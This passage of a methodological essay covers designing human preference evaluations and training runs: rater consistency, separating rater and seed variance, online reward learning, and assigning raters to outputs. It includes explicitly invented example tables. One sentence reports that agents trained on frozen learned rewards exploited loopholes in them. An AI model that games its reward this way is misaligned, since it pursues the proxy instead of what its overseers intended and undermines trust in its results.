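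An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), gives a much better picture of how stable people are because its repeats were planned in advance. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, the patients differed in the years of life they stood to gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled, so the experiment checked consistency across both time and order. The analysis includes the 52 people who made at least 300 choices.

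Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often. It can't fall below 50%.

| Pair of patients | Chose the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three clear cases | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Controversial case 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial case 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial case 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

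Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs, and a few chose almost at random in one of the controversial cases. This supports the claim that a single answer to a difficult question can mislead. But some of the results are also good evidence for the perspectivists. In the second controversial case, two different people would agree about 50% of the time, while the same person would repeat a choice about 80% of the time, as estimated from the average stability and its spread. The earlier formula then implies that two participants' favourites coincide in about half of cases, so the group really was divided and random slips account for only a small part of its disagreement.

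A second analysis seems to contradict this, but it understates how consistent people are with themselves because some of its models were trained on sparse data. Boerstler and colleagues trained a model on each participant's choices and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Predictions from two sessions with the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for two different people. They find this small difference surprising. However, each single-session model was trained on only about 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions. Even for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without error, the single-session models' predictions matched on only 88.6% of pairs.

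Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. Participants changed their answers more often when the two scores were close, which suggests that they did so because they found the two patients nearly equal. Someone who is indifferent between two patients can have a settled view and still choose either one. The samples were small and the participants had no personal stake in the decision, so the exact rates may not apply to people who compare chatbot answers, but the gap between clear and controversial cases is so large that it probably does.

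### Inattention and better noise models

Inattention may not explain why most inconsistent raters change their answers, though the people in PluriHarms had reason to tire. They answered 60 questions about themselves and then rated 150 prompts, and half of them needed more than 65 minutes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items, and that the inconsistencies depend on wording and content. The kidney study supports this argument, because it discarded every session with a failed attention check and still found that people changed their answers. Careless people would probably have been quick, but in the three controversial cases people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10 seconds for the others.

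Another objection is that statisticians can already handle unreliable raters. In the extended Bradley-Terry model, for example, a rater whose precision $\beta_j$ is near zero has almost no influence on the result. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a single noise scale can't distinguish a response that contains no information from one that is informative only for a particular wording. They add that the errors tend to go in one direction, though their evidence for this is the ratio that favours strict raters.

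Their reply is stronger for wording than for random answers. If a fifth of all judgements are coin flips and the new model wins 60% of the others, its overall win rate is 58%. Random answers make an improvement look smaller and make it harder to detect, but they don't turn a loss into a win. A wording that pushes most raters the same way can turn a loss into a win, and no noise model can correct for it unless the data include more than one wording. When every rater sees every pair only once, a model can separate instability from taste only by making assumptions about how tastes vary, so better noise models don't remove the need for repeated items.

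Estimating a precision for each rater may also be the wrong approach. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and the other traits they examined explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. Lasting differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the remaining variance, while differences between themes accounted for about half. If the ratio measures instability at all, people are unstable on particular subjects, and removing whole raters would discard many good labels.

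### Consistent raters who mean different things

Even a rater who passes all four checks may not be measuring what the developer wanted. Suppose a user writes that they have lost their job. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and always prefers the answer that lists benefits to claim, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and always prefers the kinder answer. Both make the same choices every time, in any order and under any rewording that keeps the word "helpful". Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that no consistency check can detect it.

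They also suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion. With a large enough group, researchers can also test for differential item functioning by comparing people who respond alike overall and looking for individual questions that they still answer differently.

If the two raters disagree because they interpret the word "helpful" differently, the developer needs a clearer question rather than a personalised model. The developer could ask separately which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. If the raters agree on both questions, they perceived the answers in the same way. They may still disagree about which quality matters more, and a perspectivist would say that this was the real difference. The developer can use the interviews and separate questions to find where a disagreement lies, but still has to decide whether raters should be free to choose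 their own meaning of "helpful".

### What repeats cost and how to use them

Checking consistency needn't be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in another session. In their example, repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Rewording 10–15% of the items takes more preparation, because someone has to write equivalent versions. A full study, with a retest of 20–30% of items after a week or two and interviews with raters, roughly doubles the cost.

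Supporters of this view consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate individual consistency, which is optimistic. With 20 repeats, the estimate for a rater who truly repeats 82% of choices would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. That is precise enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank the other raters. Pooling 20 repeats from each of 40 raters gives the group's average self-consistency to within about 3 points, which is precise enough to calculate how much disagreement comes from taste.

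Nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting labels by these checks produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. There are reasons to doubt that it does. Leaving out the raters with poor agreement rates didn't help in OpenAI's summarization project. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that people are least stable on close calls, but that their choices there reveal the most about how they weigh one consideration against another. A developer who deleted every unstable label would mainly keep the comparisons on which almost everyone already agrees.

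## Assigning raters and seeds to training runs

A developer limited to 15 training runs has to decide how many raters' labels and how many seeds to use, and how to combine them.

Let each run's result be the trained model's lead, the number of percentage points by which its win rate against a fixed baseline exceeds 50%. Suppose that the same judging raters evaluate every model, on enough prompts that chance in the judging hardly matters. The lead of a model trained on rater $i$'s labels with seed $j$ is then

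$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the method's average lead over all raters and seeds, $a_i$ is the effect of using rater $i$'s labels and $e_{ij}$ is the effect of that run's seed. In the earlier formula for the error in a win rate, the rater variance came from judging raters. Here it comes from training raters.

### What each design can measure

Suppose the variance is 20 between training raters and 30 between seeds, so the standard deviations are about 4.5 and 5.5 points. The table compares three ways to use 15 runs when every run has the same number of labels.

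| Design | Raters | Standard error implied by the spread between runs | Full standard error | What the analyst can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels pooled, 15 seeds | 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | Seed variance only |
| One rater per run | 15 | 1.8 | 1.8 | The sum of the two variances |
| Each rater's labels used with three seeds | 5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Each variance separately |

When all 15 models learn from the same pooled labels, the choice of raters shifts every result equally and adds nothing to the spread between them. If we simplify by treating a pool's effect as the average of its members' effects, the full standard error is $\sqrt{20/5 + 30/15} \approx 2.4$ points, but the spread between runs reflects only the 1.4 points that come from seeds. Even with unlimited seeds, the full error would still be 2 points, although the error estimated from the runs would fall to zero. This difference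 doesn't matter for a claim about one published dataset, because its raters are fixed.

Using several pools of raters helps less when the pools overlap. In InstructGPT's reward-model test, each training pool contained four of the five groups of raters, so any two pools shared three groups. Under the same simplification, the variance between such pools is a quarter of the variance between pools of the same size with no raters in common.

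Giving each run its own rater and seed makes the 15 results independent, so their ordinary standard error is a fair guide to what would happen with a new rater and a new seed. It is also the smallest full error in the table. But the analyst can estimate only the total variance of 50, not the separate contributions of raters and seeds, so the developer doesn't know whether to train its raters better or make its algorithm more stable. This design also requires each of 15 people to label a full dataset.

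A developer can also get 15 runs by having five raters each label the full dataset and training on each person's labels with three seeds. Runs with the same labels differ only because of their seeds, so the analyst can estimate the variance from seeds and the variance from raters separately. The average has a larger error, however, because it reflects only five people's tastes. Both designs measure models trained on one person's labels, and a model trained on many people's labels may respond differently. A developer can avoid that problem by replacing each rater with a separate group of raters.

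To compare two training algorithms, a developer can have each rater teach both and then subtract one model's lead from the other's. A careless rater hurts both models, so much of the damage cancels. If each rater affects the two algorithms equally, the difference has a variance of $2 \times 30 = 60$, compared with $2 \times (20 + 30) = 100$ when different people teach them. With five raters per algorithm, the standard error is 3.5 points instead of 4.5. Pairing doesn't reduce the variance if a rater's effect on one algorithm is unrelated to their effect on the other. With a single run for each rater and algorithm, the analyst can't tell whether a model did well because the rater's labels suit that algorithm or because the seed was lucky.

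### Five raters and three seeds

The following leads are invented, for a design in which five raters each label a dataset and the developer trains three times on each rater's labels.

| Training rater | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 28 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 19 | 14 | 31 |
| 5 | 21 | 9 | 18 | 16 | 39 |

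The five variances in the last column average 30. This is the mean square within raters, and it estimates the seed variance. The variance of the five averages is also 30, and multiplying it by the three runs behind each average gives a mean square between raters of 90. Some of that 90 comes from seeds, because an average of three runs still contains a third of the seed variance. The analyst therefore subtracts before dividing:

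$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} = 30, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} = \frac{90 - 30}{3} = 20.$$

The differences between raters are not significant at the 5% level, even though rater 5's average is eight times rater 1's. The test statistic is $F = 90/30 = 3.0$, and with five raters and 15 runs it must exceed 3.48 to be significant. If the raters had no effect, seeds alone would produce an $F$ of 3.0 or more about 7% of the time.

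The result is not evidence that the raters are alike either. If the true rater variance is 20 and the true seed variance is 30, an experiment of this size will reach significance only about 38% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 16 raters with three seeds each, or 48 runs. The 95% interval for the ratio of rater variance to seed variance runs from 0 to 8.5, so the raters might be irrelevant or might matter far more than the seeds.

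Dropping the raters from the calculation because $F$ was not significant would be a mistake. Treating the 15 runs as independent gives an average lead of 10 points with a 95% interval from 6.2 to 13.8. Accounting for the fact that the runs share only five raters gives a standard error of $\sqrt{90/15} \approx 2.4$ and an interval from 3.2 to 16.8. The model beats the baseline under both calculations, but if the average lead were 5 points with the same spread, only the narrower interval would exclude zero.

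If the developer could double the number of runs, the choice between adding raters and adding seeds would depend on the question. Ten raters with three seeds each would cut the standard error of the average lead to 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for five raters with six seeds each. But five raters with six seeds would be slightly better for detecting whether raters differ at all, with a 70% chance of detecting a real difference, compared with about 62% for ten raters with three seeds.

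The calculation assumes that every run has a fresh seed, so that seeds are nested within raters. If the developer uses the same three seeds for every rater, raters and seeds are crossed. Runs with the same seed may then start from the same weights and process the data in the same order, which makes comparisons between raters fairer. But one lucky seed could raise all five raters' results at once, so the average lead would depend on three seeds rather than 15.

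### When raters have to label again

A developer can reuse labels from a fixed dataset across training runs. In DPO, for example, a new seed may change the order of the comparisons but not the comparisons themselves. Reinforcement learning with a finished reward model also needs no new labels from raters, because the reward model scores the new outputs that the language model produces in each run.

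Some methods collect raters' judgments during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this approach to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. While an agent practised, a program showed a contractor pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the contractor chose the better clip in each pair. The program used these choices to update several reward predictors, and the agent then practised with the average of their predictions as its reward. When selecting pairs to show, the program gave priority to those on which the predictors disagreed most.

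A new seed changes what the agent does and where the predictors disagree, so each run produces different questions for the rater. Labels from an earlier run can't be reused, and the rater has to label again for each seed. Five raters and three seeds therefore require 15 labelling jobs instead of five. The spread between one rater's runs then includes the effects of practice, fatigue and any change of mind between jobs, as well as the effect of the seed.

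The time needed to collect human labels helps to explain why early studies used so few. For the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared training on 700 queries answered by a human rater with training on 350, 700 or 1,400 queries answered by a program using the task's true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per query, and each experiment with human feedback took up between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

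In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used up to 6,800 labels per run, about nine hours of work at their rate of 750 an hour. Contractors had to return to the task roughly every six hours while the agent trained. They report the spread across three runs of each experiment, but when they compared learned rewards with the games' real scores, they had only one run with human labels. For the synthetic labels, they chose the most successful seed, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the human rater. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three runs will on average score about 0.85 standard deviations higher than a single run.

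They also observed that humans mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. To test how much this mattered, they added errors to synthetic labels at various rates. Errors at the human rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare.

Some departures from the game's score reflected the rater's priorities rather than mistakes. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the human rater punished deaths, which do not affect the score, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Another rater might have taught the agent differently, but there is no way to tell from one human-labelled run.

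Freezing the reward model from an earlier run would avoid the extra labelling, but it is a different method from online training and can produce different results. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models from their best runs. In three games, these agents did much worse than agents whose reward models kept receiving new labels, because they found loopholes in the learned rewards and no rater was there to mark the resulting behaviour as bad.

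### Five students who taught two algorithms

An experiment in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) is a good model for using human raters to compare online algorithms. RIME is a training algorithm designed to detect wrong labels and ignore or reverse them. It builds on PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm that treats the labels it receives as correct. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no robotics background to teach both algorithms to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do backflips. The students knew the goal but received no other guidance.

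For each student, the procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers started the RIME and PEBBLE training programs at the same time.
2. When both programs had paused to wait for labels, the researchers combined their pairs of clips and shuffled them, without marking which program had produced which pair.
3. The student chose the better clip in each pair.
4. Each answer went back to the program that had produced the pair, which updated its reward model and resumed training.

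PEBBLE and RIME used 100 labels, in sessions of 10, and the researchers never mixed labels from different students. Shuffling prevented students from deliberately favouring one algorithm and spread practice and tiredness evenly over both. A paired design without shuffling would be weaker, because a student who taught PEBBLE first would have more practice by the time they taught RIME.

The students' choices disagreed with a hand-written reward function for backflips almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They may have worked very quickly, as each spent about five minutes labelling. If that time covers 100 labels for each algorithm, they made a choice every 1.5 seconds, while Christiano's contractors took at least twice as long per choice.

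Even so, RIME learned to do consecutive backflips, and Cheng and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed PEBBLE. This would be surprising if the students' errors were random, because RIME failed in a separate test where a scripted teacher (a program that answers from the true reward) reversed labels at random. It failed at an error rate of 40% on one task and 45% on another, even with ten times the usual minimum number of labels. The tasks differ from Hopper, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the students mostly erred on close pairs or wanted a slightly different backflip from the one the reward function describes. Either would make their labels more useful than labels with the same rate of random errors.

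The experiment produced five paired results, one for each student, but the paper's text doesn't report them. Readers need these results to judge whether the advantage depends on the rater. The text describes learning curves for the two algorithms and one error rate for the whole group, so readers can't tell from it whether RIME won with all five students or whether one very poor teacher accounts for most of the 40%. Listing each student's error rate and two final scores would have answered both questions.

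Each student taught each algorithm only once, so even if the individual results had shown PEBBLE beating RIME for one student, the cause could have been that student's labels or an unlucky seed. A second pair of runs for each student would have helped to distinguish the two, and would have taken about 20 more minutes per person, including waiting time.

By contrast, Cheng and colleagues ran every algorithm ten times on each task in their main experiments with scripted teachers. These runs measure variation from the seed and from random label errors, but not variation between people, because the scripted teacher always applies the same reward function.

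### How much seeds matter

In some of the scripted experiments, the teacher made no mistakes, which isolates the effect of the seed especially well. With such a teacher, a robot arm trained with PEBBLE succeeded at pressing a button in 100% of attempts in all five runs. When the task was to hammer a screw into a wall, the success rate averaged 37%, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 100, a spread that large means that some runs mostly succeeded while others mostly failed. If five students had each taught one of those runs, an analyst could easily have concluded that some students were far better teachers than others.

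The hammer task is an extreme case, and large language models usually vary less. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied how the seed affects instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers rather than preferences. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when a choice is reworded. On average, the bias scores varied slightly more across three seeds than the MMLU scores did, but some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another.

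Preference learning often aims to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows, so comparing seeds on a knowledge test may make training look more stable than it is for the behaviour that raters care about. The evidence for this is indirect because the study used no human raters or preference labels.

Itzhak and colleagues studied two language models with different biases. The original models differed in both their initial training and their instruction data, so it was unclear which had caused the difference in biases. The researchers trained each model on each dataset separately, using three seeds, for a total of 12 runs. Models with the same initial training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. A preference-learning team could copy this design by replacing the two datasets with labels from two raters or two groups of raters.

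### Seeds and raters in separate tests

Some current papers, such as *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, vary only the seed. Others vary both the seed and the rater, but in different parts of the study.

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make additional preference pairs from a model's mistakes. Suppose a prompt asks for two bullet points and the model writes three. Ordinary DPO data pair this answer with a corrected one and mark it as worse. Wang and colleagues add a second prompt that asks for three bullet points, so that the original answer is now the better one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without these reverse pairs and tested it on IFEval, an automatic benchmark of instruction following.

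| Run | Ordinary pairs | With reverse pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 87.36 | 90.27 | 2.91 |
| Seed 42 | 87.62 | 88.05 | 0.43 |
| Seed 43 | 87.67 | 88.96 | 1.29 |
| Seed 44 | 88.09 | 89.47 | 1.38 |

The new method beat ordinary pairs with all three seeds in the seed check, but by an average of only 1.0 point, about a third of its advantage in the main comparison. The new method scored higher in the main comparison than in any of its three seed-check runs, and ordinary pairs scored lower than in any of theirs. Chance probably inflated the advantage in the main comparison, though a difference in set-up could also explain it. The three differences give a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 2.3 points, so even the smaller advantage is uncertain.

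The study used human raters only to audit 200 reverse comparisons that were kept out of training. Three people judged each comparison without knowing which answer was supposed to win, and the majority chose the intended answer 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the method produces sensible labels. But the raters saw no answers from the models trained with the three seeds, so raters and seeds were not crossed. The study therefore can't show whether people prefer the new model's answers, how much that preference varies between raters, or whether it would hold with a different seed.

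The training labels also came from a single source, a language model from Google's Gemini family, which wrote and checked the reverse prompts. Wang and colleagues built another test set with a second language model, Kimi-K2.6, and the new method again did well on it. They didn't train any models on Kimi's labels, so the seed check covers only models trained on Gemini's.

Training on every combination of label source and seed would have been cheap in this case. Each main DPO run took 1.6 GPU-hours, so five sets of labels and three seeds would take 24 GPU-hours, which would cost $120 even at $5 per GPU-hour. Having five people each label all 1,725 training pairs at 50 cents a pair would cost about $4,300. Once the labels exist, additional seeds cost almost nothing for a model this small, which is a strong reason to train on each rater's labels more than once.

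However, if a model takes thousands of GPU-hours to train and the developer can do only three or four runs, it would be better to give each run a separate group of raters and a new seed. The developer could not then tell the effects of raters and seeds apart, but the spread between runs would include both.

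## Assigning raters to outputs, and choosing between more prompts and more ratings

When the training runs finish, a developer has to decide which raters will judge which outputs, and whether to spend the budget on more prompts or more ratings per output. Some of the best evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers often rank a dozen or more systems at once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of organising such an evaluation by measuring how often repeating it would give the same ranking.

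### Stable ranking probability

Suppose that two studies use the same design. The second supports the first if it preserves the direction of every statistically significant difference in the first, even if those differences are no longer significant. For $M$ studies, the stable ranking probability is the share of ordered pairs for which this holds:

$$\text{SRP} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{a \ne b} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{study } b \text{ preserves every significant difference in study } a\big].$$

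In an invented example, study 1 finds system A significantly better than B and C, and B slightly but not significantly better than C. Study 2 ranks them A, C, B, with every difference significant. Study 2 preserves both of study 1's significant differences, but study 1 doesn't preserve study 2's finding that C beats B. The significant differences are all preserved in only one of the two directions, so the probability for these two studies is 50%.

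The measure is strict. If 60 of the 105 pairs among fifteen systems differed significantly, and each difference had an independent 99% chance of keeping its direction, a repeat study would preserve all 60 only 55% of the time. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because some systems differ so much that nearly every study ranks them correctly, and ordinary rank correlations mostly reflect those easy cases. However, a study with no significant differences counts as perfectly stable, so it is safest to compare designs with the same number of ratings.

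### Simulated studies from real ratings

The raters were professional translators. They marked each error in a translation as major or minor, and a weighting scheme turned the errors into a score. The data cover 181 English documents, which 15 systems translated into German and 13 into Chinese. Three raters, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, scored every system's translation of a given document. In total, the raters produced nearly 140,000 ratings of segments, most of which were single sentences.

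Riley and colleagues had three ratings of every translation, so they could simulate studies with fewer ratings. For each simulated study, they chose some of the documents, kept one of the three ratings for each translation according to the design they were testing, and ranked the systems. They usually simulated 250 studies for each combination of design and number of documents.

These repeats all draw on the same raters. If three people split the work equally in every simulated study, a preference that most of them have will affect every ranking in the same way and make the rankings look stable. The results therefore show how stable the rankings are when a developer reassigns work among the same people, and they would probably be less stable with new raters.

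### One rater for all the systems

Stability improved most when one rater scored all the systems' translations of a document. This roughly doubled stability in English-German compared with unrestricted assignment, and the gain in English-Chinese was also large. Having each rater score the same number of translations from every system, but not necessarily of the same documents, also helped considerably, though results were generally less stable than with one rater per document.

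If each rater scores the same number of outputs from every system, a lenient rater, such as Ana in the earlier example, cannot raise one system's average more than another's. But if Ana is lenient about news articles and strict about conversations, system A still benefits when she scores its news articles and system B's conversations. Having her score both systems on the same documents removes that advantage too.

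In a pairwise comparison, the same rater judges both outputs. Differences between raters can still distort the results when a developer ranks several models by their win rates against a common baseline. If one group of raters compares model A with the baseline and another group compares model B with it, A's higher win rate may only reflect who judged it. To avoid this, each rater should make both comparisons on the same prompts.

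Showing the two outputs together may also help. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three raters scored all the translations of a document, first one at a time and later in pairs. When two translations contained the same error, raters who saw them separately marked the same words in both only 27% of the time in Chinese-English and 45% in English-German. Raters who saw them side by side did so 68% and 79% of the time. Agreement between raters improved less, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.22 to 0.25 and from 0.23 to 0.36. The separate ratings date from 2023 and the paired ones from 2024, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

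### Equal and unequal workloads

Many rating platforms let fast workers do as much as they like, so a few people can supply most of the ratings. Rankings were more stable with equal workloads in English-German, but with very unequal workloads in English-Chinese.

Riley and colleagues attribute this to how the raters disagreed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two raters ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders.

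| Average agreement between two raters | English-German | English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems on one document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking systems on all the documents both had rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The Chinese raters disagreed more about single documents, but their disagreements mostly cancelled out over a large set. In the studies that divided the work most unequally, one person rated nearly all of a set of about 90 documents, and it hardly mattered who. When three people shared the set, the ranking depended on who got which document. The German raters had more lasting differences in how they ranked the systems, so when a few people did most of the rating, the result depended on who they were.

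Part of the Chinese result may be an artefact. Each of the two sets of documents had three possible raters, so there were only nine ways to give each set to a single rater. About one in nine pairs of the most unequal studies would therefore contain almost the same ratings and agree automatically.

It is also a poor reason to have one person do most of the rating when a developer wants to make a claim about people in general. If rater $j$ does a share $w_j$ of the rating, the variance from differences between raters is $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} \sum_j w_j^2$. With five equal workloads, the sum is 0.20. If one rater does 60% of the work and the other four do 10% each, the sum is 0.40, the same as for 2.5 raters with equal workloads. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise on individual documents.

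### Rescaling scores afterwards

A developer who has already collected badly distributed ratings can try to correct them. The most effective correction in the study was the z-score, which subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores. It helped substantially when a few raters gave most of the ratings or when raters had scored different systems on different documents. In the English-Chinese data, it could make up for the lack of grouping. The gains were smaller when the evaluation was already well designed, so Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly.

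That pattern makes sense. If every rater scores every system on the same documents, subtracting a rater's average lowers every system's score equally, so it can't change their order. Only the division can affect the order, because it stops raters who use a wide range of scores from having more influence than others. In a study without grouping, the subtraction removes leniency, but it can also remove real differences between systems. If Ana scored mostly outputs from the best system, her average would be high partly because those outputs were good.

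### One rating on twice as many documents

Riley and colleagues also compared one rating on each of $n$ documents with two ratings on each of $n/2$, keeping the total number of ratings the same. One rating per translation was consistently more stable in both language pairs. They drew new documents for each simulated study in this test, so the result includes the error from the choice of documents.

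They expect the answer to depend on whether raters or documents contribute more noise. For a comparison of averages, a simple model gives a more general answer. Divide the variance of a single judgement in the earlier win-rate formula into a part that comes from the prompt and a remainder. With $N$ prompts and $K$ ratings of each, and leaving seeds aside, the variance of the win rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}{NK}.$$

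A budget of 1,000 judgements fixes $NK$, so the last term is the same for every split. The middle term is smallest when $N$ is as large as possible, which means one rating per prompt. Noisy raters increase the last term but don't change this conclusion. The conclusion assumes that a new prompt costs nothing, that the remaining errors are independent and that the number of raters stays the same.

### Why other studies recommend many ratings

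Two simulation studies seem to contradict this. Homan and colleagues found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for several common measures, and that as many as 100 could be worthwhile. With 1,000 items, their tests needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect a difference in mean absolute error. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) concluded that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough, usually with more than 10 per item, if the developer chooses a suitable measure.

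Both studies measure how closely a model reproduces people's ratings of items such as toxic comments, not whether people prefer one model's outputs. They use simulations like those described earlier, with model A as an ideal imitation of people and model B as an altered copy. More ratings per item help because the measures aren't simple averages.

Suppose that people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. Model A's ratings have the same average as people's, and model B's average is 10 points too high. If we compare one rating from each model with one human rating, A is off by 22.6 points on average and B by 24.0, because ordinary disagreement between people hides most of B's bias. If we compare averages of 100 ratings, A is off by 2.3 points and B by 10.0, so the gap between the models' errors grows from 1.4 points to 7.7. By contrast, if a preference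 evaluation averages raters' scores for two systems, a true 10-point difference between the systems has an expected size of 10 points with any number of ratings.

The best split also depends on the measure and the size of the difference. Homan and colleagues conclude that more items are better when the measure counts the items on which A comes closer than B, but their detailed results only partly support this. For this measure, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 50 when B was much worse, but at a smaller difference it was 100 in six of the seven datasets.

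Pandita and colleagues simulated yes-or-no and other categorical ratings, with up to 500 per item. Their accuracy measure compares only the most common label, while total variation compares the share of each label. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates the difference with two examples with the same majority label, though the raters lean more clearly towards "toxic" in one. The next table shows how often A came out ahead when 2,500 ratings were divided in different ways, using a distribution based on real toxicity ratings.

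| Comments | Ratings per comment | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 250 | 10 | 65% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 10 | 250 | 23% | 87% |

When models were compared on accuracy, collecting more ratings per comment made clear wins for A less common. With many ratings, both models' most common label usually matches the human one, and B's random errors rarely change it. The table counts only clear wins for A, so a low percentage doesn't mean that B usually won. For total variation, 250 ratings on each of 10 comments did only slightly better than one rating on each of 2,500 comments.

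The tests covered five real datasets and four measures, for 20 cases in total. In 13 of them, at the smallest budget that gave a significant result, the best split used more than 10 ratings per item. For total variation, p-values were lowest with 40 to 240 ratings per item, but confidence intervals were narrowest with 1 to 8. A developer who wants to measure the size of a difference may therefore need a different split between items and ratings per item than one who only wants to detect a difference.

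Some of the recommended splits would be too risky for a real evaluation. For tweets about changing jobs, one measure did best when all 500 ratings went to a single tweet. This works in the simulation because B's distribution of answers is wrong for every item. A real model may be better than its baseline at coding and worse at giving advice, and an evaluation with one prompt couldn't detect that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated their results on newly collected data. Homan and colleagues explain how to adapt their method to human ratings of generated text when there are no human answers for comparison, but they don't test that case.

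The type of rater explains less of the conflict than it may seem. Riley and colleagues used experts and warn that their advice may not apply to other raters. They cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, which found that crowd workers' translation scores needed at least 15 ratings per item to correlate well with the true scores. But that study aimed for an accurate score for each item. When only the average over many prompts matters, errors on different prompts can cancel even if each score is unreliable. Crowd work still needs some overlap between raters to identify careless ones.

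### Ten people or a thousand

In papers, "ten raters" often means ten ratings per item. With 100 prompts, the resulting 1,000 ratings could come from ten people who each rated everything or from 1,000 people who each rated one output. Homan and colleagues and Pandita and colleagues simulate ratings as independent across items, which is closer to the second case. The bootstrap in Pandita and colleagues' 2026 paper drops that assumption when it keeps each rater's judgements of different items together.

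The next table applies the variance formula to a budget of 1,000 judgements. As in the earlier example, the standard deviation between raters is 0.08 and the total standard deviation of a single judgement is 0.5. The part of that total due to the prompt has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is an invented value. The entries are standard errors of the win rate in percentage points.

| Prompts | Ratings per prompt | 10 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters |
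|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 100 | – | 8.1 | 8.0 |

Ten people who each judge 100 different prompts give about the same precision as 100 people who each judge 10 prompts from a shared set of 100. Increasing the number of people from 10 to 100 matters a great deal, but a second rating per prompt makes little difference. A report that gives only the number of ratings per item leaves out the number of raters, which is the figure readers most need to generalise to other people.

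### What a reliability of 0.8 means

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) studied how many ratings an output needs in preference data. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had 48 people rate the responses as text and 46 others rate them as synthetic speech, all on a slider from 1 to 100. Each person was assigned 20 prompts, so each response received about nine ratings in each format.

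They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is closely related to the generalizability coefficient. For the average of $k$ ratings, it is

$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{remainder}})/k}.$$

The numerator is the variance due to real differences between responses, and the rest of the denominator is error. A value of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in the average ratings comes from these differences, not that raters agree 80% of the time.

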